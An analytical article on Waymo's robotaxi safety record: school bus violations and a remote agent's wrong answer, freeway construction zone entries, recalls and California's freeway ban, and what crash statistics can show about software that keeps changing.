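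In early December, after the first of these violations but before the rest, Waymo tested two cars at the district's premises. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Such a session can show how a car's cameras respond to different lights, but it includes too few encounters to show that a rare fault is gone. If the cars had approached the buses 100 times, they would have had only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters.

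### The wrong answer from a remote agent

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, has examined one of the later violations in detail and published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. Nobody was hurt.

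The recall described a different fault. In this incident, the car stopped correctly, and the NTSB does not suggest that it drove on to avoid obstructing anyone. Waymo's November repair may have worked as intended and still not have prevented this violation.

Remote assistance is a useful safeguard when a car is unsure and can wait safely. In this case, stopping was already the safe fallback, and the answer ended it. Even a low rate of human error matters in a large fleet. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped school buses a week, ask for help with one in 20, and get a wrong "No" once in 100 questions:

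3,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 1.5 violations a week

A wrong "No" is more serious than a wrong "Yes" because it may put a child in danger, while a wrong "Yes" may delay a passenger by a minute. Waymo could therefore make "No" harder to give, for example by requiring two agents to agree. If the agents' errors were independent, this would cut the rate of wrong "No" answers from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but glare on the camera could mislead both agents.

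The software could also refuse to drive on while it still detects a possible stop arm. Aurora, a driverless truck company, describes a similar principle in answers published by Senator Markey's office. Its remote staff can only advise, and the truck follows their advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. This protects against some bad advice, but it helps less when the software relies on the agent for a fact it can't confirm itself. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the criteria by which its software or a remote agent decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

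### Did the remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency also wants to establish what caused the incidents.

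The remedy clearly did not end the hazard, but it could still have reduced it, even if most incidents happened after the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 25 in the following 35 weeks of school. Most would have happened after the repair, although the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. People were also looking harder for violations in the later period.

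NHTSA's incident totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). They probably include many incidents that the Austin school district had not reported by January, because only five of the 24 violations it had counted by then came after the fix.

Austin's numbers are too small to show whether the repair reduced violations. Before the repair, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. In the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January, it recorded five, compared with the 12 expected at the old rate. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing five or fewer. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the schools were open for only five of them, seven or eight violations would be expected at the old rate, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would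 be about 24%.

In its reply to the query, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". The last known incident in Austin was on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo car passed a bus loading children, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

If Waymo's statement is accurate, it is good evidence of improvement. Even allowing for the summer holidays, schools were open for at least 18 weeks between then and November. If Austin's cameras had still been catching one violation every four weeks, the chance of 18 weeks without any would have been only about 1%. However, citations are an incomplete measure because many districts have no bus cameras, and even Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation.

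NHTSA and Waymo may both be right, because the November 2025 remedy may have fixed one cause and left others, which Waymo then dealt with over the winter and spring. To check this, NHTSA would need to know, for each software version, how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered, how many they passed illegally, and what caused each violation. It requested all of this information in December 2025. Investigators could then see whether a particular version had reduced the rate of illegal passes and whether the fault named in the recall had ever come back.

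### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers here?

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Peña said in January that the company was confident its performance was "superior to human drivers". That is a low standard, since human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey-based estimate cited by Blad. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January.

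Koopman nevertheless estimates that Waymo did far worse than human drivers. Its roughly 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers in the area had more than 7,000, which he estimates at around one for every 100 cars. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply 1,000 miles per car a week, over four times as many as a private car driven 12,000 miles a year. Waymo's rate per mile would therefore be about three times that of human drivers.

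That figure is rough because it mixes violations from before and after the repair, and because nobody has published how many stopped buses either group encountered. Counting only the violations after the repair would make the two rates too close to tell apart with this method. The public figures therefore don't show whether Waymo's claim is true.

The district's police also note that about 98% of cited drivers did not get a second citation that semester, and Koopman concludes that people are easier to train than a robotaxi. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if only one driver in 100 gets a citation in a semester, most cited drivers would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing.

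### Driving near schools during a repair

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused the demand.

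There is a serious argument for the refusal, but Waymo's crash figures do not justify what it did, even if they are right. Without robotaxis, many of their passengers would travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses and may injure more people in other ways. Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. How far such figures hold for software that keeps changing is a separate question.

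Waymo had other options besides withdrawing its cars for eight hours a day or carrying on as before. Koopman suggests that it could have avoided scheduled bus stops when buses use them, or treated every stopped school bus as loading, regardless of its lights. School districts have lists of their stops, and Austin has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Any of these measures would have reduced the hazard while keeping most of the benefit of robotaxis. The relevant comparison was therefore between robotaxis that drove normally near school buses and robotaxis that took extra care.

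Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers also could not justify driving with the faulty software, because the claim was about the repaired version. According to the recall filing, the company began to analyse the comparative risk only on 30 October, when the faulty software had been in use on the road for more than a month.

Average human driving is also a poor standard for such a simple situation. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. By that standard, a robotaxi should wait for the bus, as a careful driver would. Britain uses the same phrase less strictly, applying it to driving as a whole.

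Waymo also stressed that nobody had been hit and that its sensors could still detect pedestrians while a car passed a bus. Twenty-four passes without a collision prove little, since they are compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, partly because of those sensors, but they cannot detect a child hidden behind a bus, and even a fast reaction may come too late once the child appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. No school bus was involved, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

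The district's demand would have removed every robotaxi from the city during those hours. This was broader than necessary, because a restriction around bus stops would have been enough. Waymo used a similarly targeted restriction a few months later, when it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in every affected car by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent fix.

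## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo refused to keep its cars off the road during school hours while it dealt with the school bus violations. But when its cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, it restricted freeway driving within days. Such a restriction narrows the operational design domain until a repair is ready, but deciding when to widen the domain again is harder. Waymo resumed freeway rides for the public in late July, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

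### The restrictions of April and May

Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025, after more than a year of trips for employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes what went wrong the following spring.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. Waymo does not say in the filing which freeways the restriction covered or when it ended.

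On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside an open lane and into lanes under construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. This condition was better than April's, which Waymo could meet by introducing its measures even if they didn't work.

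| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into closed zones in Phoenix, followed by the first restriction |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Second restriction |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways |
| 29 June | The last driverless cars receive the update |
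| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

### Two causes and their repairs

Waymo gives two causes in the filing. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo does not break the Bay Area entries down by cause.

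Driving software often compares possible paths by adding up penalties for the dangers on each one. To illustrate the second cause, suppose a car comes up behind a slow truck, next to a lane closed off by cones. The penalties below are invented, since the filing does not explain how Waymo's software weighs dangers.

| Software | Construction zone recognised? | Penalty for braking behind the truck | Penalty for driving between the cones | What the car does |
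|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old priorities | Yes | 30 | 20 | Enters the zone |
| Old priorities | No | 30 | 0 | Enters the zone |
| New priorities | Yes | 30 | 100 | Brakes |
| New priorities | No | 30 | 0 | Enters the zone |

Waymo had to repair both recognition and priorities, because a car can enter the zone either when it has not recognised it or when its software ranks the zone as the lesser danger. Waymo could not simply forbid cars to cross a line of cones, because crossing may be the best option for a car that can't stop in time for a crash ahead.

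The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible fallback because the car does not have to be certain before it acts. At a typical hard braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 10 metres from 25 mph, so slowing down would make a worker in the closed lane much safer even if the car had entered by mistake.

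Waymo now also tries to identify planned construction zones in advance, and its remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one.

### What could have justified the return in June

Engineers could have started by replaying the 13 recorded entries with the new software. Failing any of them would have been a reason to stay off freeways, but passing all of them would have proved little, because the engineers had designed the repair around them. They also needed to test the software on closures they had not used to design the repair, with different signs, cone spacing and lighting, and with a truck or debris in the open lane to test the priorities.

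The next step would be to test the software at real closures, with a trained driver ready to take over. If 100 cars each pass three closures a night, they will make 3,000 passes in ten nights. If no car tries to enter a closure, Waymo can be 95% confident that the software would try to enter fewer than one in 1,000, provided the passes are independent. They would not be independent if the cars kept passing the same 30 closures.

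Even this test might have missed the problem. In the autumn, the fleet had 11 entries in 40 days, or about two a week. If its cars passed 5,000 closures a week (an invented figure), that is one entry in about 2,600 closures. At that rate, the software would have about one chance in three of getting through 3,000 closures without a mistake. To show that the fleet would have fewer than one entry a month, Waymo would need about 65,000 closures without one. Simulation can supply many of these, but only if the simulated closures resemble real ones.

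The remaining doubt is a reason to return in stages, and Waymo did so. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed on 29 July in Phoenix, for people who had joined a list in the app. This was nearly five weeks after the date in the recall filing, so Waymo was more cautious than the filing suggests. But a small first stage may reveal little, as the warehouse example showed. If the cars did a tenth of their autumn freeway driving during those weeks and were as likely as before to enter a closed lane, the expected number of entries was 0.9, with about a 40% chance of seeing none.

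Waymo resumed freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo. It could instead have returned only to stretches of freeway with no scheduled construction.

### What the filings leave out

The public filings contain none of the evidence that would settle whether the June return was reasonable. Waymo does not say how many closures its cars passed before or after the update, or give the results of any test of the repair. It mentions "other events" besides those of 18 May in its account of the second restriction, but does not describe them. Its Safety Board asked on 1 June for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones and decided on the recall a week later, but the filing does not describe that information.

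Waymo (2026) says elsewhere that its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and it has published the acceptance criteria. The filing does not show whether the repaired software went through that review or how it scored.

Outsiders also could not judge the repair in advance, because Waymo did not describe the separate parts of the repair until 2 July, a week after cars had begun to return to freeways. The first version of the filing, dated 17 June, described the repair only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols".

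Regulators may have known more, since Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators. A count of closures passed and closures entered would reveal very little to a competitor, although companies have fair reasons to keep private some test details that can expose how their software works. The filings mention no outside body that had to agree before the cars returned, so the decision seems to have been Waymo's own.

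### The entries in autumn

Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None involved a collision or injury.

The last three are probably the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incidents to 5 November. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

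A day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

The autumn entries came almost as often as the spring ones. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, part of which fell under the first restriction, and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The repair may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars passed in either period.

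It is also unclear why the count starts in October. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 18 entries between 29 July and the end of September. A slow return to freeways would lower that number, and there may have been earlier entries that the recall does not cover. But if there were none, the software, the kind of construction or something else probably changed around the start of October. Waymo might be able to roll back a new release if that was the cause, but no earlier version is safe to return to if the June repair never covered these closures.

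Entries also tended to come several at a time, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car wrongly enters a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo could close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a construction zone there. The first car would still be in danger, but the ones behind it would not follow. The filing on the June remedy does not mention such a rule.

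In April, Waymo restricted freeway driving after six entries, but in autumn its freeway service was still running after eight. According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and eight events over five weeks may well have looked isolated when considered one at a time. A threshold chosen before the cars returned would have avoided this problem. For example, a rule ending freeway driving after three entries in any 30 days would have taken the cars off freeways by 6 November, before the entries of 9 November.

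### California's ban and the second recall

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permits on 11 November to bar the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that these operations pose "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

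Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its entire driverless fleet. The interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy, and the DMV had not said when it would decide on the ban.

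The DMV, not Waymo alone, will now decide whether the company's cars can return to California freeways. Waymo must first give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This is a clear improvement on June, because the people judging the evidence will not lose revenue while the cars stay off freeways. However, the published conditions set no numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of entries per 1,000 closures. Without one, the DMV may find it hard to refuse a company that has tested a great deal, or to explain to the public why it accepted the results.

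### Floods and hand signals

For other hazards, Waymo has imposed narrower restrictions, or none that it has made public. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault was in how the car responded to a hazard it had correctly detected.

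The same day, Waymo introduced the weather limits and map changes for times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall of 3,791 vehicles followed in May, with these measures as its interim remedy. Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, so NHTSA required it to describe one in an amended report.

The other recall filed on 19 November concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently treated the instruction as expired once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, 13 days before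 it filed the recall.

| Recall | Hazard | Restriction during the repair | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | Driving on into a flooded lane | Weather limits and map changes | In development when Waymo filed the recall |
| 26E035 | Entering freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving | Software update in June |
| 26E086 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway rides | None by 30 November |
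| Manual traffic control | Moving off against an officer's signals | None reported | Software update finished on 6 November |

An operator can use a narrower restriction when it knows in advance where a hazard will occur. Forecasts show heavy rain and maps show low-lying roads, so Waymo could exclude many of the dangerous combinations and keep driving elsewhere. That restriction would not cover a road flooded by a burst pipe on a dry day. Highway agencies schedule much of their construction, but a crash can close a lane within minutes, so avoiding only scheduled work leaves some of the risk from closed freeway lanes, while avoiding freeways removes all of it. Officers may direct traffic at almost any intersection, so a restriction that reliably avoided them would have to cover nearly the whole service.

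### What California's regulators can restrict

The DMV approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. They allow it to limit the size of a company's fleet, the places where its cars drive, their speed, or the weather they drive in. The department therefore has options between leaving a permit alone and suspending it. These limits act on different parts of the risk:

- Halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of entries, from two a week to one, but each car would be as dangerous as before.
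- A ban on freeways removes the hazard completely for as long as it lasts.
- A speed limit would make a collision with a worker less severe without preventing entries. On a freeway, a slow car also creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it.
- A weather limit suits flooding but would do little about construction zones, which are there in clear weather too.

Barring the cars from freeways was therefore the best fit for the hazard the DMV had found.

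The rules also let local officials respond to an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that autonomous vehicles may not enter and that any already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can send the boundary electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A company whose cars violate the order may have its permit restricted or suspended. Such an order could keep a second and third car out of a closure, but only after an official learned that the first had entered.

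These powers matter because the tests required before deployment cover few miles compared with the miles driven in use. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. NHTSA estimated in late 2025 that Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, a rate at which it covers 50,000 miles in about four hours. A fault that appears a few times a month across the whole fleet would almost certainly not appear in such a test.

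### Partial restriction or full suspension

The main argument for restricting only freeway driving is that the known hazard exists only there. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, and a full suspension would send many of those passengers to human drivers, as in the school bus case. But a partial restriction makes some trips longer, and cars that would have used a freeway spend more time on streets with pedestrians and school buses.

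Critics could reply that the software is the same on every road, so if it can misjudge the priority of a construction zone on a freeway, it might do so at roadworks in a city, where workers stand just as close to traffic. The manual traffic control recall followed a collision and concerned intersections, which a freeway ban does not affect. Waymo had also already tried twice to fix the freeway problem, with operational measures in April and software in June, which gives less reason to trust its next assurance.

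These are good reasons to examine how the cars behave at city roadworks, but they don't justify taking the whole fleet off the road. Lower speeds in cities give the software more time and make mistakes less severe. The public record of these recalls also contains no similar series of cars driving into city construction zones.

Full suspension is easier to justify when a regulator cannot rely on what the company tells it, as with Cruise, a rival robotaxi company. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits. The DMV had suspended them in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the department found that the company had misrepresented safety information. In Waymo's case, the DMV says it objects to how the cars drive. The argument for a partial restriction would be much weaker if the department learned that Waymo had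 withheld information about cars entering closed lanes, or if cars began to enter closed lanes on city streets.

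## What crash records show about a fleet whose software keeps changing

Waymo answered complaints about school buses partly by pointing to how rarely its cars crash. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Counting crashes regardless of fault, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But Waymo changed the driving software repeatedly over those miles, so the 82% figure combines results from earlier versions with those from the version passengers ride with today.

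### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rates come from police records and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far.

It then adjusts for place, because drivers crash more often per mile in dense parts of a city. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a taxi fleet drives half its miles in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with 4, the rate human drivers would average with the same mix. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in this way, because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

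The human injury rate also needs a correction for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, whereas a federal order requires Waymo to report every crash with a claimed injury. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers a little.

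Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage includes both cars, so both have to count as crashed. Because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make its record look almost twice as bad as it is.

### How certain the reductions are

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only on graphs. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact, which leaves out little chance variation because human drivers cover so many more miles.

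| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at that rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The reduction in serious crashes is the largest, but it is based on three events. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two additional serious cases would lower the reduction to 91%, which would still be impressive.

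The improvement over human drivers varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running into the car ahead but has less control over whether the driver behind runs into it.

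### Checks and criticisms from outside

The best independent check on Waymo's assessment of its own safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method from Waymo's on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports on automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, instead of estimating the human crashes missing from police records. They concluded that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of the 736 crashes they kept, across all companies.

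That left Waymo with 64 crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, it was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

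The researchers acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. But the federal data record police involvement in only 68% of the crashes the researchers judged clearly reportable, which suggests they counted too many Waymo crashes rather than too few.

The two studies' benchmarks differ most for San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. Under-reporting explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the adjustment for place, because the streets where Waymo's cars drive most are much busier than the regional average. The choice of benchmark matters because San Francisco accounts for 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. If the lower rate, corrected for under-reporting, were right, the overall reduction would fall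 from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends more on the benchmark than the narrow interval in the table suggests.

Small samples can also make a fleet look less safe than it is. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. That figure comes from two crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to more than three times that rate.

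Critics also point out that many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries is due to empty cars.

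The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of their low rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re led this research together with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

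According to Quartz (2026), analysts are concerned that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, but it doesn't bias the comparison, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn against extending their result to new cities or other companies.

Like the UK government, they point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo answers that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate cannot be calculated in the same way. It says it uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether software is safe enough, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

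Outsiders can't make the same check on Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. If intersection crashes are a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars are relatively good at intersections, but they could still crash more often than human drivers overall.

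Crash reports are also harder to compare over time because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. Waymo (2025) explains that companies no longer have to report some crashes that injure nobody and cause no more than $1,000 of damage, but still have to report such a crash if the automated vehicle hit something. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could therefore result from the new rules. Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers, and expects the change not to affect data on more serious outcomes.

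### The rule of three

Deaths are too rare for any of these methods. Waymo doesn't report them separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful test.

The number of miles needed follows from a short calculation. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). A rate is too high to be believable, at 95% confidence, if it would leave less than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

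e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 2.996, or about 3

With no events in *n* miles, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same rule gives the 300,000 encounters that the warehouse robot needed.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

*n* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

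To show that its cars' death rate is below the human one, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the company would need data that include about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if its cars had the human death rate.

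Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, which is still too few to show that its death rate is below the human average. Three of its crashes caused serious injury or worse, a category that includes deaths. The upper bound on the death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, which is just above the human average, and 2.9 if all three were.

The target is also debatable. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, partly because the researchers counted every vehicle in a crash. By that standard, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. A company should choose its benchmark before it sees its crash record.

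### Counting only the current release

All these calculations assume a constant crash rate, but a new software release may change it. In March 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a release used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. The table shows what could be learned over that distance if the release had Waymo's average crash rate.

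| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's average rate | What 24 million miles could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 91 | 16 | 71–90% fewer than human drivers |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 39 | 7 | 63–93% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 5 | 0.3 | At least 42% fewer, if there are none |
| Death | 0.3 | Not published | Almost nothing |

Six weeks of driving is enough to show that a release causes far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but it is far too short to compare deaths. If the fleet drove 24 million miles in that time without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the national average. Bringing that bound down to the national average would take 275 million miles without a death, or 16 months on unchanged software, and the company would have to leave known faults unfixed throughout.

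### What pooling releases assumes

Waymo avoids this problem by combining the miles driven by every release. The combined record is a fair basis for estimating how many crashes the fleet has prevented so far. But applying its crash rate to the newest release assumes that this release is about as safe as the earlier ones, which is what a company has to show after an update.

Suppose a release doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 24 million miles of the record. The fleet would have about 199 injury crashes instead of 183, and the published reduction would fall from 82% to about 81%, a change small enough to go unnoticed. But counting that release separately would show 32 crashes where 16 were expected, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

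Waymo argues that splitting the miles by software release weakens the statistics, and that researchers routinely group different products when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Splitting the miles does reduce precision for serious injuries, but there are enough injury crashes to publish results by release, or at least by quarter, alongside the total.

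The existing figures offer some reassurance. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March, and the figure was still 82% three months and about 50 million miles later. If the crash rate had doubled for that whole quarter, the reduction would have fallen to about 79%. The IIHS study also found no sign that safety had worsened. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, though the difference could be chance. A long series of releases without a visible jump in crashes is evidence that Waymo's updates are usually harmless, but it can't show that the next one will be.

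### Carrying evidence over to a new release

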